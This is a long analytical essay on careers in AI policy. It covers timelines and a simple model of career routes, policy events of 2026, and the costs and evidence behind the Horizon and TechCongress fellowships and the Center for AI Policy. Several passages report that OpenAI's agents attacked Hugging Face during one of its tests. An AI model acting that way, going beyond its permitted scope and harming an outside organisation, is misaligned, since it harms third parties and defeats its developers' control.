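All three legislators ran for Congress in 2026. Wiener and Rutinel won, and NDTV Profit describes them as the architects of two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws. Wiener will take over Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan. Wiener led Chan by 41% to 28% in the June primary with half the votes counted (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, 2026, *Scott Wiener, 'lefty Jew' who said Israel committed genocide, advances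 in California*). AI was only one of his themes, alongside housing, health care and immigration enforcement.

Bores put AI safety at the centre of his campaign and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%. The AI industry spent heavily against Bores, but according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Lasher was the favourite from the start. Lasher had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring member, and had been Hochul's director of policy. Both endorsed him, and his years as a trusted aide were a bigger advantage than Bores' famous AI law.

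The legal requirements for running for national office are light. A member of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25, have been a US citizen for seven years and live in the state they represent. A candidate for the House of Commons must be at least 18, be a British, Irish or eligible Commonwealth citizen, collect ten signatures and pay a £500 deposit.

Winning is much harder, and there is no good estimate of a newcomer's odds. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by the pro-regulation group Public First won in 2026, but they included sitting members, and such groups look for candidates who have a chance of winning. The New York primary better illustrates the risk for newcomers. At least eight people ran for one seat, and one of them, software engineer Chris Diep, got less than 1% of the vote, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of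 Our Time"*.

A seat in a state legislature is usually an easier first target than one in Congress. A New York Assembly district has about 135,000 people, compared with about 760,000 in a typical congressional district. California is an exception, since its state senators represent almost a million people each. Election timing also affects what a state legislator risks by running for Congress. Wiener was in the middle of a four-year term and could have stayed in the state Senate if he had lost. New York elects its Assembly and its members of Congress in the same year, so Bores had to give up his seat to run.

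### Who should go where

London is the first place to look for a researcher or engineer who can already test AI models, whatever their nationality. A generalist has less reason to move there. British graduates with several years to spare can try the civil service, while those already active in a political party may do better working for a politician who could become a minister. Research fellowships can also help people change fields. GovAI, a research organisation, says people from its programmes went on to the AI Security Institute and the US Senate in 2025.

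Brussels suits EU citizens who like legal detail, especially lawyers and engineers who would enjoy arguing with a company about whether its tests are adequate. It would frustrate someone who wants to write new laws, at least until the Commission proposes one.

For an American without contacts in Washington, a state legislator's office is a good place to start, particularly in California or New York. An aide there may get to draft a whole bill, and can take that experience to Washington if the legislator wins a seat in Congress, as two have just done. Running for office makes sense only for people who have local roots and would want the job even in a year when nobody asked about AI. Anyone else will probably do more for AI safety by working for a candidate who meets both conditions.

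## How should short timelines change a career plan?

People tend to gain influence in government by staying for years. A newcomer to Congress usually needs two to five years to reach a job that is mainly about policy, and a British Fast Streamer needs about four to reach middle management. But many people who worry about AI safety now expect transformative AI within a few years. They may miss the important decisions if they spend those years qualifying, or be too junior to affect them if they rush in.

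The usual advice is to build career capital first, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs more useful. 80,000 Hours tells people starting out in policy to do this rather than hold out for a job on AI. It suggests judging a first job by whom they would meet, what they would learn about how policymaking works, which skills they would practise and how good the job would look to the next employer. By those standards, answering phones in Congress can be better than a job on AI somewhere obscure. An older list of valuable AI jobs on the blog Cold Takes says that government work "probably takes a long time to have impact."

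By August 2026 some people in AI policy were urging nearly the reverse. They argue that superintelligence could be one to four years away, and that most of what anyone achieves in policy before then will happen during a few short windows. Because nobody can predict when those windows will open, they say people should prepare broadly, work close to where officials make decisions and be ready to move fast. Their model is March 2020, when some of the most useful people had spent years planning for a pandemic, but others had the right job and reacted quickly. They also recommend rethinking the plan every few months and retrying ideas that failed, since officials who ignored a proposal might want it later the same year.

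They add that newcomers have become leading experts on a narrow question in about a year, because the questions are so new that one person can read almost everything written on them. This is believable, given that Wasil was briefing congressional aides within about three months of starting policy work. But people remember the newcomers who succeeded, and nobody has counted how many did not.

Congressional offices give important work to people they have come to trust, and someone who changes jobs whenever the news changes will never get much of it. Being ready when Congress is open to acting therefore mostly means staying in the same job.

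### A simple model

Suppose that each year there is a chance p that governments and companies make the decisive choices about AI, after which influence is worth nothing. Route A, perhaps a junior job in Congress, gives influence 1 after one year. Route B, perhaps a long degree and then a better job, gives influence 3 after five. The choices are still open after one year with probability 1 − p, and after five years with probability (1 − p)^5, so

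value of A = 1 − p

value of B = 3(1 − p)^5

| Chance each year that the decisive choices are made (p) | Value of A | Value of B | Influence B would need to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 7.7 |

The routes tie at a p of about 24%. The 3 is invented, so the last column is the most useful. For a reader who thinks p is 30%, four extra years of preparation are worthwhile only if they would make that reader more than four times as influential.

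The model undervalues A because it leaves out any promotion for the junior aide. If A's influence rises to 2 after five years, A is worth (1 − p) + (1 − p)^5, and the value of p at which the two options tie falls to about 16%.

It is unfair to B in other ways. Students can influence policy while they study, for example by sending evidence to the US government's AI testing centre when it asks for comments. Seniority also matters a lot in some policy windows. Few junior aides could have done what Rohit Kumar did in Mitch McConnell's negotiations with Joe Biden. If B's influence were 6 instead of 3, the tie point would rise to about 36%.

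Being unsure about p also helps B. For someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, the right method is to work out each route's value at both numbers and then average, which gives B 1.00 and A 0.75. Putting the average p, 25%, into the formulas would instead give A a narrow win, by 0.75 to 0.71. B gains from the correct method because its long preparation is so valuable if AI turns out to be slow. Promotion can put A ahead again, because the route is worth 1.08 for an aide who rises to influence 2.

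If an intermediate route, such as a short master's degree followed by a fellowship, gave influence 2 after three years, it would beat both original routes at any p between about 18% and 29%.

### How fast is AI moving?

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research are a rough guide to p, which nobody has measured. In the spring of 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60%, or about 30% a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%.

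Some public warnings are much more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or topple the government within six months. But even people who fear AI takeover usually think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

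Many of them shortened their timelines in November because of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, though METR considers that figure uncertain. METR found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the next year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

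Outsiders can't properly check this result because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Employees' impressions are not much help either, since those using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the speed-up METR measured.

METR's update of 20 November covers models that the public can use and reports their "time horizons". A model has a one-hour time horizon if it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,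 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

The trend looks more reliable than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even that error matters little for career planning, because at METR's doubling time it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

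A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Time horizons are defined by a 50% success rate, so this suggests a horizon far shorter than 27 hours. Success also varied widely, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. But the 46% was up from 23% in March, so Naam's point is better evidence that AI has further to go than that its progress has slowed.

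These findings make it hard to defend a p close to zero or a plan that depends on everything happening in 2027. For someone interested mainly in loss of control, a p between 10% and 30% a year seems reasonable, and the model produces opposite results at 10% and 30%.

The people making the forecasts can also change p. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Such a slowdown would make long preparation more attractive.

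### Will institutions set the speed?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. For instance, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless somebody reforms the trials. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which likened AI to electricity and the internet.

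They are also sceptical that AI will soon do AI research unaided. Most tests of this use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own first test, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, officials will still be making important choices about AI in medicine, schools, courts and workplaces in the 2040s, and people will have plenty of time to become experts first. Their argument is less reassuring about loss of control. During one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face, which didn't require any hospital or employer to reorganise itself first. If a developer lost control of a far more capable model, the model could do great harm before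 most organisations had adopted it.

The right p therefore depends on the problem. Someone who wants to reform drug trials has time for a doctorate, since the work will probably still need doing afterwards. Someone who wants to influence how the government tests the next few generations of models should assume they have much less time.

### The policy windows of 2026

Several events in 2026 caught officials' attention suddenly, so they offer a rough test of the advice to be in position and move fast.

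In April Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute could publish its findings within days because its testers were already on staff, while the equivalent American centre was losing its new director. Even a brilliant graduate student in London could not have joined the institute in time to help.

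The US government's June order to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left even less time to react. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Anyone who wanted to narrow the order had to already be in the administration or know someone there they could reach quickly.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill on reporting AI incidents was already about a month old when the attack on Hugging Face became public in late July. Irwin reported in October that it was still the only bill that would have forced OpenAI to be open about the attack. Moran had prepared it with staff who also covered other subjects, before he decided to hire an AI specialist.

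After the attack, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about it and OpenAI's response, as LaCasse reports, and planned a subcommittee investigation. A senator can send such a letter without majority support, and an aide who understands AI testing can make the questions much harder to dodge.

In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic created another opportunity for AI legislation. He warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that this was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. They thought it was the only realistic chance of passing one before the November elections. No career plan could have anticipated Coxon's resignation, but an aide already working for any of the three senators would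 suddenly have had much more work to do.

OpenAI was also in a position to influence policy. On 9 September it emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass basic AI safety legislation. A few companies had seen outlines of the White House's voluntary AI security framework while more than two dozen advocates were still writing letters asking the administration to publish it.

Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for members of Congress with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hinton had built his reputation over decades, while Cotra could offer recent, direct knowledge of the event that worried members. Both kinds of expert can get invited, but Hinton and Cotra had each started working on the subject before that summer.

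More than four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, Congress does not appear to have passed any of the resulting safety bills, and those still pending will expire in January. It has produced mainly letters, briefings and drafts, whereas the PATRIOT Act became law about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029, which is slow for people worried about 2027. California had also passed an AI safety law the year before, so it might have adopted these without the attack.

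The year's events fit the claim that policy windows are hard to predict and favour people who are already in position. They give less support to the idea that a window will bring most of a career's impact, because in Congress even an alarming incident and a ready bill were not enough to pass a law. The executive branch acted fastest, and an official there could influence an outcome within a day. But those jobs are insecure, and an official with no say in the order to Anthropic would still have had to carry it out.

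Another opportunity to work on AI policy in Congress may come soon. If House Democrats overcome the resistance to a special panel on AI, the panel could issue subpoenas and would need staff. Someone who starts a doctorate in the autumn would miss the hiring.

### A long degree or an early job

80,000 Hours changes its advice for people who expect the most important decisions to be made in the next three to five years. It says they should still build career capital, but work on AI earlier. It suggests fellowships, a short or part-time master's degree instead of a law degree or doctorate, and jobs in Congress, many of which require only a bachelor's degree.

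Whether students should stay in a degree depends on how much of it is left. Suppose it takes a year to find a useful job, whether a student leaves now or graduates first. If the chance of transformative AI arriving is 20% each year, a six-year doctorate would have to make a new student 3.8 times as influential to be worth doing. At 30%, the figure is 8.5. For a student with two years left, the figures are 1.6 and 2.0.

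A doctorate might well double someone's influence, particularly if it teaches them to evaluate AI models or qualifies them for a science fellowship in Congress, but it seems unlikely to multiply it by eight. The Horizon Fellowship accepts three years of relevant experience in place of a PhD, so a graduate could qualify in half the time while being paid. Students close to finishing a doctorate should usually finish, but people who have not started should usually look for a job first, unless they want technical work that requires the degree or care mostly about problems that will take decades.

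thezvi argues that a good plan has to work if the crucial events come in 2027 and still have a fallback if they come later. An early job does better on this test than a long degree. An aide who finds in 2031 that AI has moved slowly can still go to law school, with better contacts than most of the class, whereas a student cannot go back to a policy window that closed in 2028. The part-time master's sounds like a way to have both, but given the hours that congressional aides work, it would suit somebody at a think tank better.

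## What does a funded placement cost, and what has it produced?

Donors pay for two of the quicker routes into government, the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships. Each fellow costs about $130,000 to $200,000 a year. The benefits are harder to establish, because the programmes mostly count people in jobs, and some of those people would have found similar jobs without help.

### Where the money came from

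Horizon grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, launched in 2021. According to *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the fellowship aimed to get more people in US policy working on Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities (those chosen out of concern for the far future), especially AI and biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot ran the programme. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls recruiting for a Georgetown University think tank in 2019 and meeting people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and few programmes could give them that experience.

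In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows of its Technology Policy Fellowship. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and it lists the same sum in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The grant went to the fellows, some of their host organisations and the costs of running the programme. Horizon, which became a separate charity in 2022, received separate grants for its launch.

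The largest gift by far was $11,837,990 from Good Ventures. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax returns, dates it to 2023, but Horizon probably had the money in 2022. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which republishes Horizon's returns, gives its 2022 revenue as $11,937,990, exactly the Good Ventures gift plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon also ended 2022 with $11.8 million in cash, more than it spent in the next two years combined.

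The table sets Horizon's accounts beside those of TechCongress, which come from ProPublica's *Techcongress Foundation*.

| Year | Horizon revenue | Horizon spending | TechCongress revenue | TechCongress spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | $2.50 million | $0.54 million |
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $0.22 million | $3.25 million | $2.37 million |
| 2023 | $4.35 million | $4.21 million | $3.66 million | $2.47 million |
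| 2024 | $13.09 million | $5.24 million | $4.63 million | $2.89 million |

Horizon's more recent donors are harder to identify. In 2024 it received $7.5 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, together 83% of its revenue. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give to charity without their names appearing on a public tax return. Some of this money may have come from Horizon's original backers, but the returns don't show this either way. The returns also stop at 2024, before Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, so they can't be used to trace any grants made under the new name.

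Grantable's list of gifts to Horizon probably counts some money twice or puts it in the wrong period. Over three years the gifts add up to $30.1 million, about $700,000 more than Horizon's entire revenue. The list also includes $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, but Horizon's return for that year doesn't report enough revenue to accommodate it.

TechCongress has a wider mix of named donors. It started in 2015 with funding from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a Ford Foundation initiative, according to InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on a site critical of left-leaning charities. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two $450,000 grants, in 2023 and 2026, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $250,000 over two years in 2024. Horizon has also given TechCongress $240,000, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*,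 which also lists Horizon grants of $150,000 to the science association AAAS and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists.

At the end of 2024, Horizon had net assets of $19.9 million, enough for nearly four years at that year's rate of spending. TechCongress had $6.2 million, enough for a little over two years. Lack of money therefore probably did not limit the number of fellows at that time. Horizon has since raised its pay and opened a more expensive programme, so a donor considering a gift now would need to know how much of its reserves remains.

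### The price of one fellow

The January 2022 grant works out to about $191,000 for each of 15 fellows. If TechCongress had about 16 fellows in 2024, as it did in 2026, it spent about $181,000 on each. These averages include recruitment, training and the programme's own staff, and the first may include some money for fellows who stayed a second year.

Most of the cost is the fellow's pay. Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a copy of Horizon's job listing, shows $113,000 in salary, $15,000 for health care, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington, or up to $134,000 in all. Binghamton University's copy of the listing for the 2027 cohort raises the salary to $130,000 and the benefits payment to $17,000, for a total of up to $153,000.

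In 2023, when the base salary was $105,000, Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the fellowship attracted people who would not later accept a government salary. That warning applies more strongly now that the base is 24% higher and well above what most congressional aides earn. But AI companies have become richer too, and the fellowship might lose people who can test a model if it offered less.

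Horizon pays still more for experience. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a Horizon fellowship that offered $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows, plus benefits. It was for people who could be useful in an executive branch office from their first day, and Horizon encouraged former government employees to apply. A donor to this programme is paying mainly for speed, which could be worth a lot after the staff cuts of 2025. The number of fellows who start careers in public service is a poor measure of such a programme, since some of them already had one.

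European placements can cost much less. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* records $461,069 for two cohorts of a seven-month programme and general support for the charity running it. That is less than 2.5 times the average cost per fellow in the first American cohort.

Of the 15 fellows in that cohort, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment. Two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Three went to agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. If only the five government posts counted, each would have cost $574,000. That figure leaves out the value of the think tank placements, since think tanks also brief officials and supply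 new administrations with staff. Still, a funder paying $191,000 per placement could not count on putting someone in government. Several of the 15 also worked on biosecurity, so a funder who cared only about AI would have got even fewer relevant placements.

### Jobs, posts and bills

TechCongress has placed 140 people, and Travis Moore told Roll Call that two-thirds of its graduates had moved into public service or nonprofits. That figure combines very different outcomes. Victoria Houed, for example, had gone on to the Commerce Department, but she spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to make the federal government more capable. That work is useful, but it no longer places a technologist inside government.

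By the summer of 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, up from about 85 a year earlier. According to the 2026 listing, all Horizon's alumni had gone into policy, public service or a graduate programme, and over 90% were in policy or government jobs, so presumably most of the rest were studying. Neither figure separates government from think tanks or shows how many alumni were still in those jobs two or three years later.

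Adding the two programmes' totals could count some people twice. Horizon labelled its $240,000 to TechCongress a "fellowship grant". Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which covers the programme before Horizon took it over, describes a partner organisation training the congressional fellows and helping them find offices. If TechCongress has done this for Horizon, some fellows belong to both programmes.

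Horizon fellows have held impressive posts at the Commerce and State departments, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House's select committee on China. Rutgers University also lists the White House. Several of these offices make or oversee the decisions people in AI safety care about most. But these are also the names a programme would choose for an advertisement, and the adverts don't give the number of fellows at each office or their seniority.

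There is less to report about what the fellows changed. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot described a fellow who helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might have struggled to find staff. Others worked on checking AI tools for unfairness, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia. Some of this work clearly mattered, but neither it nor the TechCongress fellows' work on broadband and antitrust was about preventing an AI catastrophe, so a donor who pays for AI expertise may end up funding work on other problems.

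Zwetsloot expects much of the benefit to be slow and hard to identify, because it consists of having enough people around who can answer officials' questions about technology. This is plausible, but it also means that outsiders might be unable to tell for years whether the programme is working well or achieving little.

According to Hewlett's grant record, TechCongress's ultimate objective is for both parties to start hiring technical staff on their own, which is a clearer test of success. Representative Nathaniel Moran's search for an AI specialist fits that objective. More such hires would be better evidence than another count of placements, but someone would still have to show that offices were copying the fellowship and not just reacting to news about AI.

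### The Founders Pledge evaluation

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, calls Horizon one of the best bets for bringing technical talent into government. Its report, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, bases this on interviews with several current and former fellows and several other people in US policy. Everyone interviewed praised Horizon's ability to find good placements. At the time, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, and all who had finished were still in policy or public service.

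All the fellows also said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is the evaluation's only evidence about counterfactual impact, and it is weak. A fellow who would otherwise have joined an agency two years later, or who was choosing between Horizon and TechCongress, could honestly say the same. Fellows also have reason to speak well of an organisation that pays them, introduces them to employers and may help with their next job. Founders Pledge does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, and it did not compare them with similar people who never became fellows.

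It acknowledges part of this, saying that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Its better argument is about the shortage. It says that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government, where hiring is slow and confusing at the federal level and jobs pay poorly by industry standards. An organisation that helps with each of these problems should bring in some people who would otherwise have stayed away. But the 1% figure is a share of all AI PhD graduates, most of whom never considered working in government. People who fill in a long application for a policy fellowship are much more likely to enter government without help.

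### Why retention can't settle it

Horizon picks people who are likely to stay. Zwetsloot said the programme has to select applicants who will accept government pay in the long run, because its goal is a career in public service. According to *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the original programme was especially keen on fellows who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI and biosecurity. These are sensible ways to choose fellows, but they make retention almost useless as a measure of the programme's effect. If Horizon chose only people who would have spent their lives in government anyway, all of its fellows would stay without the programme having changed anything.

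Some fellows have already worked for the government when they apply. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a Naval Academy graduate who had recently supported senior leaders at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, and a designer who had worked on projects for federal health agencies. The fellowship may have put them where they were more useful, but it did not introduce them to public service.

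The fellowship's effect is the difference between the share of fellows who end up in policy and the share of equally promising rejected applicants who do. If 90% of fellows and 60% of those applicants end up in policy, the fellowship adds 30 people for every 100 it supports. If 80% of those applicants do, it adds only 10, although Horizon would report the same 90% in either case.

The effect may be larger than ten in 100. Open Philanthropy expected most of its fellows to have no policy experience, and congressional offices seldom hire people without it above the entry level. TechCongress recruits engineers who might otherwise have stayed in industry, and a third of its graduates do not go on to public service or nonprofits, which suggests that it accepts some people who are not already committed to such work. But a strong applicant who is turned down by one programme can try another, so the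 more fellowships donors pay for, the less each one affects who gets into government.

### Cost per additional fellow-year

A donor can allow for this with a simple sum:

cost per additional fellow-year = cost of a fellow for a year ÷ share who would not otherwise have entered

For a 2026 Horizon fellow on $134,000, a share of three in ten gives $134,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $447,000, before overheads. Nobody has measured the share, so the table shows results for higher and lower values. The last column uses the first cohort's average cost, which includes overheads, and assumes each fellow stays for one year.

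| Share who would not otherwise have entered | 2026 pay and support ($134,000) | 2027 pay and support ($153,000) | First cohort's full average cost ($191,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,340,000 | $1,530,000 | $1,913,000 |
| 30% | $447,000 | $510,000 | $638,000 |
| 50% | $268,000 | $306,000 | $383,000 |
| 80% | $168,000 | $191,000 | $239,000 |

The cost per additional person depends far more on the share of people who would not have come otherwise, which is unknown, than on the price of a placement. Raising that share from 10% to 50% cuts the cost by four-fifths, whereas the pay rise between 2026 and 2027 added only 14%. A programme could therefore improve its value more by choosing such people than by paying them less, even if a few more of them then returned to industry. A funder that rewards high retention encourages programmes to choose people who would have come anyway.

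The calculation understates the value of fellowships in two ways. First, someone who would have entered government anyway may get a much better post as a fellow, such as a job with a Senate committee instead of one at a front desk. Second, the donor pays for only a year or two of a career that can last longer. If each additional fellow stays for four more years on another employer's payroll, the $447,000 pays for five years of work, at about $89,000 a year.

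But those later years are worth less than they seem. A fellow usually adds to the staff, whereas someone in a permanent job has taken the place of another candidate, so only the difference between what the two would achieve counts. Years in the 2030s are also worth little to a donor who thinks the decisive choices will come before then.

If a new fellow is useful for only six months of the first year, the cost of a useful additional year doubles to nearly $900,000. This is a good argument for paying for second years, which also need no new recruitment or training.

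None of these figures is the cost of a change in policy. If one additional fellow-year in 20 led to an important improvement in a law, rule or safety test that would not otherwise have happened, each improvement would cost about $9 million, at $447,000 a year. If one in 200 did, each would cost about $90 million. Nothing that Horizon, TechCongress or Founders Pledge has published narrows that range, and neither does the research on congressional staff. A donor who supports fellowships therefore relies mostly on a judgement about how much a well-placed specialist can do.

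### How to find out

The easiest improvement would be for each programme to look up what happened to the finalists it rejected. House payroll records are public, and most people list their jobs online, so this would take a researcher a few weeks. Rejected finalists are probably somewhat weaker or less committed than fellows, so the fellows would have done at least as well as them even without the fellowship. The gap between the two groups' outcomes would therefore be a rough upper limit on the fellowship's effect. If 75% of the rejected finalists were working in policy three years later, the gap could be at most 25 percentage points, and Horizon could hardly claim to have brought in three fellows out of ten.

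A more exact method is to compare people close to the cut-off. The programme scores its finalists before deciding how many to take, and keeps the scores. Some years later, researchers plot each person's score against whether they work in government, with separate lines for those above and below the cut-off. Both lines will probably slope upwards, because better candidates should be more likely to work in government whether or not they were accepted. But the candidates themselves should not change suddenly at the cut-off, so if the share in government jumps there, the fellowship is the likely cause.

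This method needs many candidates near the cutoff, and it fails if staff adjust scores to admit someone they like. It measures the effect only on borderline candidates, which would suit a donor deciding whether to pay for five more places, because those places would go to people near the cutoff.

A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. Horizon could admit its ten best finalists outright, then draw lots among the next 20 for ten more places. It would lose little in fellow quality, since selectors can't reliably tell the eleventh-best candidate from the thirtieth by interview and a short work test. Any large difference that later appeared between the lottery's winners and losers would come from the fellowship, as in the randomised trials with legislators.

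The sample needed is manageable if the effect is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 60%, researchers need about 32 people in each group, which this lottery would supply in its fourth year. To detect a gap between 90% and 80%, they would need about 200 in each group, or 20 years of cohorts. Programmes could reach these numbers sooner by pooling their results. Researchers would then have to wait a few more years to see who stayed, so the answer would be no use to a donor who expects transformative AI very soon.

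Some of the losers would join TechCongress or an AAAS fellowship instead, so the comparison would measure what Horizon adds when other fellowships already exist. That is the right measure for a donor deciding whether to fund Horizon, but it would underestimate what fellowships achieve as a group.

A lottery among applicants can show who gets into government, but to test whether their presence changes anything, the programme would have to randomise which offices get fellows. TechCongress fellows have had far more offers than they could accept, so many offices that wanted a fellow must have gone without. Each fellow could name two offices they would be equally happy to join and be assigned to one by coin toss. Researchers could then compare the AI bills, hearing questions and letters to agencies from the offices that got a fellow with those from the offices that didn't, much as Crowley and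 colleagues did in their trial with congressional offices.

With 16 fellows a year, this would also take time, and counting the documents would not measure their quality. The researchers could ask technical experts to grade the documents without telling them which offices had a fellow. Fellows might dislike having their office chosen at random, but those with no preference between two offices would lose nothing.

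## Would the same money do more elsewhere?

A donor who pays for a placement can't spend the same money on an advocacy group, policy research, technical work on AI safety or an election. To compare these, the donor needs an estimate for each of them:

value per dollar = chance of changing an important decision × value of the change ÷ cost

For a placement, the chance that matters is the chance that an *additional* person changes a decision, at a cost of about $447,000 a year if three fellows in ten would not otherwise have entered government. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance at which a placement is worth paying for:

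break-even chance = cost of the additional person × value per dollar of the best alternative ÷ value of the change

The cost is the only part of this comparison that anyone knows even roughly, but one advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, left enough records to attempt the calculation.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, spent about two years lobbying Congress for laws strong enough to make human extinction from AI much less likely. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced models, with independent auditors, stricter liability and emergency powers. Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon, so the staff also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning. Most of what is known about the group comes from its director, Jason Green-Lowe, and a former employee, both of whom want donors to spend more on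 advocacy.

The staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides and gave eight briefings that reached more than 150 aides. In three cases, an office accepted the group's edits to a draft bill, including broader powers for a safety office, financial independence for safety officials and new authority for agencies that could use it well. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican representative it had endorsed, later questioned AI companies' chief executives in language that echoed its candidate survey.

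That is one accepted edit for every 135 meetings. The former employee admits that nobody really knows whether the work had an impact. Much of it was meant to have its effect later, when a crisis made Congress want help. The attack on Hugging Face came about a year after the group closed, and its hundreds of contacts and its draft bills might have been very useful then.

The group also made mistakes. It hired too fast, so some people ended up in jobs that didn't suit them, and it lacked technical expertise. A restructuring fixed only some of these problems. Staff disagreed about the best way to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

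The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, supported the group more than once, but most large AI safety funders turned it down. An Open Philanthropy employee had written, in a personal capacity, that the group was doing good work and improving quickly. But Open Philanthropy decided against a grant, and the group ran out of money. The former employee first blamed a general reluctance to fund advocacy. Several people who knew the funders said the group's failings mattered more, and the former employee came to think they were at least partly right.

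### One sum, two answers

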